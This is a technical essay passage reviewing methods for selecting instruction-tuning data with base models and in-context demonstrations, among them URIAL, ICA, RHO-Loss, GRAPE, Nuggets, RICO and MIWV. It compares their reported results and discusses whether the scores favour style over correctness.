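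### The missing experiment

Lin and colleagues suggest several uses for URIAL, including finding out what a base model lacks before fine-tuning. They do not suggest using it to score training examples. The data selection papers closest to this idea put retrieved examples or the model's own answers in the prompt, or use no demonstrations.

The experiment would be fairly cheap. A developer would take a base model with little chatbot text in its training data, such as Llama-2, and a large pool of candidate examples, some with deliberate errors. The base model would compute the loss of every candidate answer twice, with the URIAL prompt and without it. A server could cache the prompt for the whole pool. The developer would then fine-tune fresh copies of the base model on selections with the same number of tokens, chosen in four ways:

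- by the contrast score, the drop in loss that URIAL causes
- by the base model's loss without a prompt
- by a fine-tuned scorer, such as a reward model
- at random

Each selection would need several training runs, because the differences may be small. The tests should include maths and factual questions with known answers, since a chat judge might favour the URIAL style. A fifth selection could use a prompt in URIAL's friendly, numbered style but with false content. If much the same examples were selected with this prompt, the score would mostly be measuring style.

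Random selection is hard to beat, and a plausible selection rule can do worse. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, fine-tuned a 16-billion-parameter model on 3.5% of a pool of two million examples. A random 3.5% gave an average of 82.58 on four benchmarks, close to the 83.25 from training on the full pool. Choosing examples with middling perplexity gave 81.87, and choosing by length gave 74.24. Their own method, which selects examples similar to the test questions, reached 83.96.

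### From a holdout set to a contrast score

*Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. Its method, in-context approximation (ICA), starts from a holdout set, a small set of trusted examples showing the behaviour wanted after training. A candidate training example is valuable if training on it would lower the model's loss on the holdout set. Measuring this directly would take a separate training run for every candidate.

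In 2022, Mindermann and colleagues found a shortcut called RHO-Loss, short for reducible holdout loss. Let D be the data used so far, H the holdout answers and c the candidate answer, with all the questions given. If training works like ideal learning from evidence, Bayes' rule gives

log p(H | D, c) = log p(c | D, H) − log p(c | D) + log p(H | D)

The left side is what the developer wants to know: how well a model trained on D and the candidate would predict the holdout answers. The last term is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. Writing the other two as losses gives the score:

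score = loss of c after training on D − loss of c after training on D and H

The equation means that a candidate helps to predict the holdout answers exactly as much as the holdout answers help to predict the candidate. The developer can therefore train once on the holdout set and use the resulting model to score every candidate, instead of training on each candidate separately. The derivation also assumes that seeing a question without its answer doesn't help the model predict the answers to other questions.

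The term that drops out here doesn't depend on the candidate's question, unlike the term missing from DPO's reward. In principle, the score can therefore be used to compare any two candidates.

D keeps growing during training, so an exact score would still require retraining on D and H at every step. RHO-Loss avoids this by training a single reference model on the holdout set alone and using it throughout. ICA needs no reference model. The current model reads holdout examples as demonstrations and then scores the candidate, with question x and answer y:

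ICA score = loss(y | x) − loss(y | holdout examples, x)

Song and colleagues used this contrast score to choose among a model's own answers, and here it is applied to answers already in a dataset.

Replacing training with a prompt is the weakest step in the argument. To justify it, Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite the same research as Song and colleagues, in which demonstrations act somewhat like a small change to the weights. Suppose they acted exactly like one small training step of size η on the holdout examples. The score would then be approximately

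η × (gradient of the candidate's loss) · (gradient of the holdout loss)

Each gradient is the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and the product is large when the gradients point the same way. A small training step on the candidate would lower the holdout loss by the amount of this product, so the score would measure how useful the candidate is for training.

The abstract of the paper's 2025 preprint claims something close to this, that ICA is equivalent to a first-order update "under a local linearization". The abstract in the proceedings of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, omits the claim and calls the method "principled" instead of "theoretically grounded". The conference's poster page still has the old wording, and neither page explains the change. Zhao and colleagues' experiments give a reason to doubt an exact equivalence, because the same SkillMix examples improved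 second answers when a model was trained on them but worsened those answers when used in the prompt. It seems best to treat ICA as a heuristic and judge it by its results.

### A worked example

Suppose the holdout set contains careful answers to science questions, and a batch of training data contains three candidates. The losses per token are invented.

| Candidate answer | Loss without demonstrations | Loss with demonstrations | ICA score | Weight |
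|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear explanation of tides | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| A complaint about a late parcel | 2.5 | 2.6 | −0.1 | 0 |

Ranking by likelihood alone would put the sentence about Paris first, because it has the lowest loss. Adding the demonstrations would not change this, since 1.1 is lower than 1.4. The explanation of tides comes first only when the texts are ranked by the difference between their losses with and without the demonstrations.

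ICA turns scores into weights by subtracting the lowest score in the batch and dividing by the range. For the sentence about Paris, this is (0.1 + 0.1) / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.29. During training, the program multiplies each example's contribution to the model update by its weight. Each weight depends on how the example's score compares with the rest of the batch, so the lowest-scoring example always gets 0, even if the whole batch is excellent. One very high score can also shrink the other weights. If a fourth candidate scored 6.9, the weight of the explanation of tides would fall from 1 to 0.1.

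Zhang, Yang and colleagues take two shortcuts to keep the method fast. For each candidate, a program retrieves the three most similar holdout examples to use as demonstrations, and the model computes all the scores once, before training begins. The second shortcut gives up one of the advantages argued for ICA, that its scores could change along with the model, but this seems to do little harm. Versions that computed the scores three, five or nine times won only 51% to 53% of comparisons against the version that computed them once.

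### How well the reweighting works

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested ICA on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In some tests, the holdout set represented the quality they wanted in the training data. For example, the training data was Alpaca, a set of machine-written answers, and the holdout examples came from a cleaned-up version of it. In other tests, the holdout set represented a topic they wanted, such as sports questions from Yahoo Answers or baking questions from SHP-2, a set of preferences from online forums. They also used ICA with DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

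The table gives the range of ICA's win rates across the four models, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Training method and data | Against unweighted training | Against RHO-Loss |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Alpaca | 71–83% | 49–51% |
| SFT, Yahoo Answers | 79–85% | 47–54% |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 61–65% | 47–52% |
| DPO, SHP-2 | 70–80% | 48–57% |
| SimPO, UltraFeedback | 62–66% | 47–51% |
| SimPO, SHP-2 | 63–94% | 46–51% |

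ICA beats unweighted training in every case and performs about as well as RHO-Loss, which is slightly ahead in 16 of the 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that a prompt can replace a specially trained scorer. ICA also added less to the training time, about 1.5% compared with about 10% for RHO-Loss.

ICA worked better with three demonstrations than with one, five or ten. Against the three-demonstration version, it won 43.5% of comparisons with one demonstration, 48.0% with five and 46.1% with ten. Discarding low-scoring examples worked worse than giving them less weight. Training on only the top half won 40.8% of comparisons against reweighting, the top quarter 48.7% and the top tenth 40.1%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran these tests on one model and one dataset, so the small lead of three demonstrations over five could be noise.

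The main experiments used only one training run per model. The Yahoo Answers experiment was repeated three times on the two 8-billion-parameter models, and the win rates over unweighted training averaged 82.9% and 81.7%, with standard deviations of 2 points or less. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the large wins, but it could explain many of the differences between ICA and RHO-Loss.

Those wins may not reflect better answers, because GPT-4o was given a reference answer from the target data and told to pick the response closer to it in content, length and style, "not necessarily the higher quality". In the Yahoo data, 16% of sports answers have five tokens or fewer, compared with 4% for other topics. For example, one question asks whether being little is an advantage in any sport, and the dataset's answer is "A Jockey." Before the training, Llama named gymnastics, wrestling and several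 other sports and explained why a shorter person might do well in them, but after training with ICA it answered "Polo."

Zhang, Yang and colleagues present this as a sign that ICA captures the target data. It does, but it moves a model towards the holdout set whatever that set is like, and most people asking the question would probably have preferred the earlier answer.

A developer could also simply train on the holdout set. In the sports experiment, this set had 3,000 examples. Models trained on the full data with ICA won only 58% of comparisons for Llama and 57% for Qwen against models trained on those examples alone. For Llama, training on the holdout set alone gave about four fifths of the improvement in perplexity. URIAL uses only three examples, which are too few to make a good training set, so selecting more data could add much more. But the selection would have to rely on those three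 examples instead of thousands.

### A test with right answers

The strongest evidence for ICA comes from the GSM8K maths problems, where the score does not depend on a judge's taste. Zhang, Yang and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems as the holdout set and damaged 40% of the remaining solutions, for example by removing or shuffling steps or having a weaker model rewrite them.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
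|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| SFT on the original solutions | 81.9% | 83.3% |
| SFT on the damaged set | 52.8% | 62.4% |
| Damaged set, reweighted with RHO-Loss | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| Damaged set, reweighted with ICA | 80.0% | 83.0% |

ICA undid 93% of the harm on Llama and nearly all of it on Qwen, and did slightly better than RHO-Loss on both. But it improved on the unmodified models by only 4.7 and 2.5 points.

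The experiment doesn't include a comparison with plain likelihood. Plain likelihood might have caught many of the same errors, because a solution with its steps in the wrong order has a low likelihood even under a model with no demonstrations. The experiment also used correct maths solutions as demonstrations, while the original URIAL prompt contains none.

The experiments provide little evidence about base models. The Llama models were Meta's fine-tuned versions, and the Qwen models have names that Alibaba normally gives to fine-tuned versions. These models already predict an answer after a question, whereas demonstrations would lower a base model's loss on almost any answer, good or bad. This reduction would probably be larger for some kinds of answer than for others, which could change how the candidates rank.

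### Plain likelihood within one question

A base model can also help select data without demonstrations. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) introduced GRAPE, which collects several answers to each question from different models, keeps the one with the highest probability under the base model, and trains the base model on the answers it kept. The idea is that training on text the model already assigns high probability disturbs less of what it learned in pretraining.

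The first experiment used about 80,000 coding, maths and logic problems, and only candidate answers that passed a correctness check. It compared GRAPE with training on answers from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest of the models that supplied answers. The scores are averages over coding and maths benchmarks.

| Base model | GRAPE | Answers from the strongest model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.3 | 32.7 | 3.6 |
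| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.5 | 38.8 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.1 | 18.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 42.9 | 13.8 |

The gain of 13.8 points is an outlier, but GRAPE was ahead on every model. It also beat training on three times as many randomly chosen correct answers. Zhang, Dai and Peng conclude that fitting the data to the base model should take priority over finding the best-looking answers.

Their second experiment is closer to ordinary assistant training. They took 350,000 instructions from the training data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, with about a million answers in total, and applied no further quality filter. On average, GRAPE scored 2.4 to 3.9 points higher than choosing a random answer to each instruction. Choosing the lowest-probability answers apparently did worst, scoring 5 to 6 points below GRAPE, although the paper labels that row "Highest".

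GRAPE's success is consistent with the worked example, in which plain likelihood chose the sentence about Paris. GRAPE only compares answers to the same question, so an easy question can't displace a hard one. Zhang, Dai and Peng draw the same distinction between their method and earlier ones that used perplexity to choose instructions. In the first experiment, the correctness check had also already removed invalid answers, so GRAPE only had to choose among valid ones.

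Training a model on more familiar answers does not always help. Training a model on answers from a fine-tuned copy of itself lowered its scores. GRAPE instead chooses the most familiar of several answers written by other sources.

Nobody appears to have added URIAL to GRAPE, though it would take little effort. The only change needed would be to put the URIAL prompt in the base model's context before computing each answer's probability. The experiment would show directly whether demonstrations make a base model better at selecting its own training data.

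### How a demonstration changes the scores

Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, show how much the style of a demonstration can affect the result. They wanted to choose the best way to generate training answers, such as asking GPT-4o for direct answers or for step-by-step ones. They measured self-aligned perplexity, which is the perplexity of a candidate answer after the model has read one of its own answers to a different question and an instruction to follow that answer's style.

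The models were fine-tuned, and the method chooses between whole strategies, not single examples. With 50 sample answers from each strategy, it picked training data that gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for the average strategy and about 63.5% for the best single strategy. The gain is small, though it was larger on tasks where extra training data helped more.

In a comparison relevant to URIAL, the researchers used the fine-tuned Mistral-7B to measure the perplexity of three styles of answer to common-sense questions from the ECQA dataset. They then repeated the measurements with a demonstration in each style. One of the styles was wordy and deliberately repetitive.

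| Style of answer | No demonstration | Step-by-step demonstration | Direct demonstration | Wordy demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 4.476 | 3.695 | 4.850 | 4.329 |
| Direct | 5.551 | 4.116 | 4.768 | 4.456 |
| Wordy | 4.944 | 4.334 | 5.615 | 4.326 |

With each demonstration, the answers in the same style have the lowest perplexity, although the margin is only 0.003 for the wordy style. The same happened on a second dataset, where some margins were also tiny. A developer who ranked candidates by their loss after the URIAL prompt would therefore favor answers in the URIAL style.

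The contrast score behaves differently. Ren and colleagues do not calculate it, but the logarithms of their figures give a rough estimate of the drop in loss per token:

| Style of answer | Drop with step-by-step demonstration | Drop with direct demonstration | Drop with wordy demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 0.19 | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| Direct | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Wordy | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.13 |

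The contrast score ranks direct answers first whichever demonstration the model reads. They started with the highest loss, so they had the most room to improve. Ren and colleagues consider the direct answers high-quality, so selecting by contrast score would have worked well here. But a high starting loss can have many causes, some of them bad. The demonstration's style still matters, because direct answers lead both other styles by the most when the demonstration is also direct.

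### Would URIAL select for style?

By the RHO-Loss derivation, if the holdout set is the URIAL prompt, the score estimates how much training on a candidate would help a model predict three particular answers, about renewable energy, a detective and a stolen sum of money. The danger is that a correct proof or a good piece of code would help very little with this, and so would score lower than another friendly answer with a numbered list.

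Friendly openings are also especially likely to raise an answer's contrast score. They contain words from the token-shift test, such as "Hello", to which a base model assigns low probability until the URIAL examples are in its prompt. An answer that opens this way therefore has a high loss without the examples and a low loss with them, which raises its score.

A score based on how much URIAL lowers an answer's loss may depend mostly on the first few tokens, since in Zhao and colleagues' tests URIAL barely changed Mistral-7B's predictions after that. Suppose that URIAL lowers the loss of a 200-token answer by 4 over the first five tokens, and by 0.005 on each of the others. About four fifths of the total drop of roughly 5 then comes from the opening, and a wrong answer that began the same way could score just as well. The first ten tokens could be left out of the calculation, but there might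 then be little left to measure.

A single error barely changes an average loss. If a model gives the correct digit in a solution a probability of 90% and a wrong digit 1%, writing the wrong one raises the total loss by ln 90, or about 4.5, which is only 0.02 per token in a 200-token solution. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. Under fairly general assumptions, if a transformer can copy an endless string with complete confidence, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly even though its average loss on them approaches zero. The result is about choosing between models, but averaging over tokens hides errors in training answers in the same way.

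Adding up the losses instead makes length matter more, because a long answer can get a high score from many small gains. ICA seems to add them up, since the scores printed in the paper go up to 15.40, far too large for an average drop per token. *DavIR* (2023) selects data with a score related to DPO's reward, and normalises that score. In its version for preference training, the normalised score depended less on the difference in length between two answers than the alternatives it tested did.

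High ICA scores aren't easy to interpret either. Zhang, Yang and colleagues show two pairs of answers and suggest that high-scoring ones tend to have a clearer structure and more complete content. The first pair fits that description. The task is to group the topics in a document about Uber, and the answer that lists five topics scores 7.45, while one that goes on describing Uber scores 1.99.

The second pair, which answers a question about types of facial recognition used in security systems, seems to show the opposite. A numbered list that explains four types scores 5.56, while a vaguer paragraph that strays into fingerprints and iris scans scores 15.40. Perhaps the list was already so predictable to the model that the demonstrations could add little. If so, a good answer can score lower because it is written in a familiar way.

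No one has measured any of this with URIAL, and a base model could behave differently. A developer may also be able to cancel much of the effect of style by comparing good demonstrations with bad ones, as Song and colleagues' improved scorer does. This would take two versions of the URIAL prompt, one normal and one with each answer paired with the wrong question. Both would have the same tone and layout, so a score based on the difference should depend more on whether an answer fits its question. Mistral-7B is evidently sensitive to such mismatches, because its own answers got much worse when Zhao and colleagues mismatched the pairs. The method would still do little to catch a relevant answer that is wrong.

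### Choosing answers or choosing questions

Most tests of a scorer measure how well it ranks answers to one question, but filtering a dataset usually means comparing answers to different questions. Two sets of scores can rank the answers to each question identically and still select different data. Suppose a scorer gives scores of 5 and 4 to two answers to one question, and 2 and 1 to two answers to another. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring answers takes both from the first question. If the developer first subtracts each question's average score, the scores become 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the top two answers come from different questions.

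In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how subtracting an average score for each question affects the quality of the selected data. They used 378 questions from HelpSteer, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, they selected the 30% of all answers that the model scored highest. The selected answers had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. They then subtracted from each answer's score the average score of twelve separately generated answers to the same question. This didn't change the ranking of answers within any question, but it lowered the average rating of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33.

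For the model with the largest loss, the subtraction replaced half of the selected answers. The removed answers had an average rating of 3.31, compared with 2.65 for their replacements. Some questions had better answers than others, and the original scores partly reflected this. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 served as judges, they also chose worse answers after the same subtraction.

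A second experiment shows that a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers to the same question can be a misleading measure of how well it selects data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without information about each question's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without this information ranked more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but the model with it selected answers rated 0.12 points higher on average.

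The contrast score also subtracts out the loss that the base model gives an answer without demonstrations. Part of that loss depends on the question, so the subtraction might remove some useful information about the question. The comparison with Modrzejewski and Radzikowski is loose, because they tested reward models and judges, not prompted base models. They also measured the ratings of the selected answers, while ICA aims to lower the loss on a holdout set. In a preliminary experiment, they found no clear difference between models trained on the two kinds of selection, so it is uncertain how much this matters after training.

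They do show that ICDPO's results, which concern answers to one question at a time, can't establish whether a contrast score is good for filtering a dataset.

Using URIAL's scores to choose across questions could also remove whole kinds of request. Code, translations and one-word answers might all get low scores, even when they are good, because they look nothing like the three examples. Instructions that ask for an unusual format could also score low, since URIAL made the smaller Llama-2 models worse at following them. A developer who kept only the top tenth might end up with mostly friendly advice.

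Choosing among the answers to each question would avoid this. The developer would keep every question, remove wrong answers where a program can check them, and use the prompted base model only to choose among the remaining answers. A preference for the URIAL style could then do only limited harm. But the unprompted base model already beats random choice by 2.4 to 3.9 points at a similar task, so the URIAL prompt would have to beat that to be worth adding.

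## What if each candidate example is itself used as the demonstration?

ICA puts trusted examples in the prompt and measures how well the model predicts a candidate. The reversed design puts the candidate in the prompt and measures how well the model does on a fixed set of test tasks. The hope is that an example that helps with many tasks when placed in the prompt is also worth training on.

The two designs would agree for an ideal learner, by the same Bayes' rule argument that supports RHO-Loss. Real models follow Bayes' rule only roughly, so the reversed design could still measure something different. It takes far more compute, because the model has to process every test task again for each candidate.

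### One-shot scoring

Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *One-Shot Learning as Instruction Data Prospector for Large Language Models*, introduced the reversed design under the name Nuggets. The model first computes s_j, its average log-probability per token for the correct answer to test task j. It then does the same with candidate z in front of the task, which gives s_j(z). The golden score is the share of the m tasks on which the candidate helps:

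GS(z) = (number of tasks where s_j(z) > s_j) / m

Here is an invented example with four test tasks and two candidates, A and B:

| Test task | No demonstration | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a rainbow | −1.50 | −1.45 | −0.90 |
| Write a polite email | −1.80 | −1.75 | −1.20 |
| Summarise a paragraph | −1.20 | −1.15 | −1.25 |
| Convert miles to kilometres | −0.90 | −0.95 | −0.95 |

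A helps on three tasks and scores 0.75. B helps on two and scores 0.5, although its average gain is eleven times as large.

Li and colleagues scored all 52,002 Alpaca examples with the base model LLaMA-7B, using 1,000 random Alpaca examples as test tasks. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on examples from different score ranges and compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003.

| Training data | Examples | Win rate | MT-Bench, first turn |
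|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 52,002 | 25.4% | 4.83 |
| Golden score up to 0.5 | 9,542 | 11.0% | 4.41 |
| Above 0.5 | 42,460 | 26.1% | 4.86 |
| Above 0.8 | 7,525 | 32.5% | 5.34 |
| Above 0.85 | 619 | 28.2% | 4.87 |

The low-scoring examples clearly made poor training data. The evidence for the top 1% is weaker than the abstract's claim that this data "substantially outperforms" the full set. The model trained on the top 1% leads by 0.04 on MT-Bench, or about three points in total over 80 answers. Its answers were also about 56% longer than those of the model trained on the full set, which may have raised its score from the judge.

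The golden score can also fail to separate candidates. When Mistral-7B scored the 52,002 examples, all but 78 scored above 0.5. This is probably because any complete question and answer shows a base model that an answer comes next, so almost every candidate helps. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the fine-tuned Mistral's win rate varied between 10.6% and 13.5%, with no clear trend.

*Small Language Model as Data Prospector for Large Language Model* (2024) estimates that scoring Alpaca this way requires about 52 million model runs.

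### RICO and the size of the gain

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RICO*, kept the size of each gain and corrected for length. They had noticed that longer prompts tend to lower perplexity even when the added text is meaningless. Their score for candidate z on task j is

[PPL(j | random text) − PPL(j | z)] / PPL(j)

where PPL(j) is the perplexity of the correct answer with nothing added, and the random text is as long as the candidate. If the perplexity is 10 with nothing added, 9 with random text and 6 with the candidate, the score is 0.3. Without the correction it would be 0.4. A candidate's overall score is its average over 1,020 test tasks, which come from outside the training pool.

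To save computation, Yang and colleagues scored only a sample of the pool and labelled the highest-scoring share as good. They then trained a copy of the target model on 4,500 labelled examples to recognise good ones. This selector processes each remaining candidate only once. The target models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-2-7B, apparently all base models.

On Llama-3.1-8B, training on the 15% of Alpaca that RICO selected gave an average of 43.4 on twelve benchmarks, compared with 38.0 for the full dataset. But a random 15% gave 40.5, so almost half of the gain came from using less data. Less data seems to help because training on Alpaca damages this model's knowledge. Its MMLU score was 55.8 after training on RICO's top 1%, 52.3 with the top 15%, and 43.3 with the full dataset. The full dataset is therefore easy to beat, and a random subset of the same size is a fairer baseline.

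RICO beats the random subset by 2.9 points, and more than three quarters of that lead comes from two tests of instruction following. Yang and colleagues chose 15% because it gave the best average on these same benchmarks, which may slightly inflate the result. The gain over full training was smaller on Qwen2.5-3B, at 1.2 points, and on Llama-2-7B RICO scored 0.1 points below full training. When GPT-4 compared answers directly, RICO did no better than LESS, a method that compares gradients and needs more compute.

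### MIWV and the search for weaknesses

Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, presented their method at the same conference, AAAI 2026. They returned to scoring the candidate itself. For each candidate, a program finds the most similar other instruction in the pool and uses that example as the demonstration. The candidate's Model Instruction Weakness Value, or MIWV, is

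loss(y | demonstration, x) − loss(y | x)

This is the contrast score with its sign reversed. ICA ranks candidates higher when a demonstration makes them easier to predict, while MIWV ranks them higher when it makes them harder. Jiang and colleagues argue that if a model does worse despite seeing a relevant example, it must lack the ability the instruction calls for.

Redundancy seems a simpler explanation. If a neighbouring example already makes an answer easy to predict, training on both examples adds little. This would also explain how opposite selection rules can both work, since ICA's demonstrations come from a trusted set, while MIWV's come from the unfiltered pool and don't indicate quality.

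The scorers were base LLaMA models. Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the top 1% of Alpaca, 520 examples, beat the same model fine-tuned on the full dataset, with wins exceeding losses by 12.7% of the questions. It also averaged 56.2 on four standard benchmarks, against 55.3. The top 1% also did better with Llama-2-13B or the WizardLM dataset, by 4% to 6% of questions and 0.1 to 1.6 benchmark points. When GPT-4 judged LLaMA-7B's answers, training on random subsets of Alpaca gave worse results than training on the full dataset, so the selection itself evidently mattered in this case.

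The result doesn't always hold. The extended version of *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) includes a test on a collection of conventional language tasks, where the top 10% did worse than the full training set in all three experiments. Only the top 30% beat the full set every time.

The extended version also prints some of the selected and rejected examples. The five low-scoring answers are "2.", "Yes.", "True.", "Fact." and "Basketball." If the nearest neighbour also has a one-word answer, it shows the model the format, which can sharply reduce the average loss on a one-word answer. MIWV may therefore be partly a filter against short answers. It doesn't reliably catch wrong answers. In one of the five high-scoring examples, the task is to remove every string containing the letter "a" from a list of four fruits, and the answer wrongly keeps banana,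 orange and grape.

### Data Whisperer and groups of candidates

In *Data Whisperer*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) put ten candidates in the prompt at once and had the model answer five other questions from the same dataset. A program marked the answers against the correct answers, and each candidate received the average mark, weighted by the model's attention to it. They repeated this with many random groups and averaged each candidate's weighted marks to get its final score.

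This method tests whether the answers are right, rather than how probable the correct ones were, and it is much faster. Selecting a tenth of the GSM8K maths problems took 17% as long as fine-tuning on all of them, while Nuggets took 126%. But the scorers were fine-tuned models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral AI, so the experiments don't directly test base models.

With a tenth of the data, Data Whisperer beat random selection for all three models on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 9.9 points. It beat training on the full dataset in only one of those nine cases, Llama on GSM8K, which is the case cited in the abstract.

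### Comparisons on the same data

No published test appears to compare RICO, MIWV and Data Whisperer with one another. Several papers compare a new method with Nuggets on the same pool, including *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026). Han and Huang's method also uses each candidate as a demonstration, but it picks test tasks related to the candidate and gives more weight to the less similar ones.

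Three of these papers also tested Superfiltering, which uses no demonstrations. A small model, such as GPT-2, measures how much each instruction helps it predict the answer, and Superfiltering selects examples where the instruction helps little. In the rows marked "win score", 1 means a tie with the model trained on the full dataset, and 1.2 means wins exceed losses by 20% of the questions.

| Study and measure | Random | Superfiltering | Nuggets | Study's own method | Full dataset |
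|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, benchmark average | 40.5 | 41.0 | 41.1 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues, win score | – | 1.19 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1 |
| Han and Huang, win score | – | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues, GSM8K | 69.7 | – | 69.4 | 72.5 | 71.4 |

The first two rows use 15% of Alpaca, the third uses 10% of a version with answers by GPT-4, and the fourth uses 10% of GSM8K. The models, in row order, are Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B.

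Each study ranks its own method first, as one might expect when a method's inventors run the test. The comparisons are more neutral for Nuggets, which does poorly. It barely differs from random selection in the two studies that tried both, and it never clearly beats Superfiltering. In Yang and colleagues' test, choosing the answers with the lowest perplexity scored 41.3, also slightly above Nuggets. ICA beat one-shot scoring too, in the ICA paper's experiments.

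Han and Huang's method beats Superfiltering by a small margin overall, but does slightly worse with Llama on the WizardLM dataset. They also checked whether difficult examples make helpful demonstrations. They describe the correlation as negative in the abstract, but report positive values of 0.39 and 0.26 in the paper. The hardest tenth of the examples and the most helpful tenth overlapped by 10% on one dataset and 14% on the other, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Difficulty is therefore a poor predictor of which examples help most in a prompt.

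### Does help in a prompt predict help from training?

Nuggets, RICo and Data Whisperer rely on the same idea as ICDPO and ICA, that a demonstration acts like a small amount of training. Li et al. and Wang et al. write out the simplified attention calculation behind it. Without the softmax, which normally turns attention scores into proportions, the output for a query q becomes (W + ΔW)q, where W depends on the test question and ΔW on the demonstration. ΔW has the form of a weight update, but the derivation doesn't show that training on the demonstration would produce the same update. In the 2025 preprint of *RICo*, Yang et al. acknowledge that in-context learning doesn't reproduce the dynamics of real training.

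Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, measured the link directly by ranking candidates by golden score and by two estimates of their value for training. The first estimate was the product of the candidate's gradient and the test task's gradient. The second came from training on the candidate for one step and checking which test answers became more probable. The table gives the rank correlation of the golden score with each estimate, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The test tasks were all Alpaca instructions, and both scorers were base models.

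| Candidates | Pythia-1B: gradients / one step | Llama-3.2-3B: gradients / one step |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Short questions | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.13 |
| Questions about a given text | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.13 / 0.26 |
| Ordinary pretraining text | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.12 / 0.05 |

The two estimates of training value agreed fairly well throughout (correlations from 0.57 to 0.88), so the weak relationship is between prompting and training. The golden score is a rough but useful guide to training value for candidates of the same kind as the test tasks, and almost no guide for other kinds. A developer choosing among code, translations and advice would need test tasks of each kind, and the scores might still not be comparable between them.

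Jiao and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 700 random examples from each score range. Using equal numbers avoids a confound in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the higher ranges contained fewer examples. The win rates are measured against the model before fine-tuning. The gradient method also selected from equally large groups.

| Golden score | Selected by golden score | Selected by gradients |
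|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Above 0.5 | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| Above 0.8 | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| Above 0.85 | 62.3% | 63.0% |
| Above 0.9 | 51.8% | 56.0% |

The golden score identified examples worth dropping, but a threshold of 0.85 worked no better than 0.5, and the very highest-scoring examples made the worst training data. Training lasted only about 33 steps at a low learning rate, so the small differences mean little. The poor result for the highest-scoring examples is harder to dismiss, because it also appeared with the gradient method and Li and colleagues saw a similar drop.

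The top examples may be too similar. Every method here except Data Whisperer scores candidates one at a time, so ten near-copies of a helpful example would all score well, even though the others would add little after training on the first. Jiao and colleagues found, in a simpler setting where a small transformer learned linear functions, that the link between prompting and training broke down as they added demonstrations. Han and Huang skip any candidate too similar to one already chosen.

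Copying can also make a demonstration look more valuable than it is. If a candidate shares phrases or a layout with a test answer, the model can reuse them, which lowers the loss without teaching it anything lasting. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found a related effect in models trained with examples in their context, which copied more and learned less in their weights when the examples were similar to the target. RICO's random text corrects for length but not for copied style. The reversed design should at least catch answers that don't fit their questions, since mismatched pairs make poor demonstrations.

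None of these methods puts a fixed alignment prompt before the candidate. With a base model, adding URIAL to both measurements might help, because URIAL would already get the model to answer, and the score would reflect only what the candidate added. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they tried 100 different fourth examples alongside URIAL's three, but they used the best ones as prompts rather than as training data. Fine-tuning a base model on the best and worst of those examples would test whether the ranking also holds for training.

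## Can the prompted model train the unprompted one?

A model with demonstrations in its context can be used to train the same model to behave similarly without them. Researchers have done this with large base models since 2021, and the trained models kept most of the prompted behaviour without the prompt. Most recent work starts from models that already had assistant training, and nobody seems to have published a test with URIAL.

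### Context distillation

The 4,600-word prompt that Askell and colleagues wrote left room for only about 1,500 more tokens in their models' context window. To get rid of it, they used context distillation, training a model without the prompt to make the same predictions as the original model with it. Its loss is

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where p₀ is the original model, C the prompt, X a passage of text and p_θ the model in training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single next token w, it is

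KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_w P(w) ln [P(w) / Q(w)]

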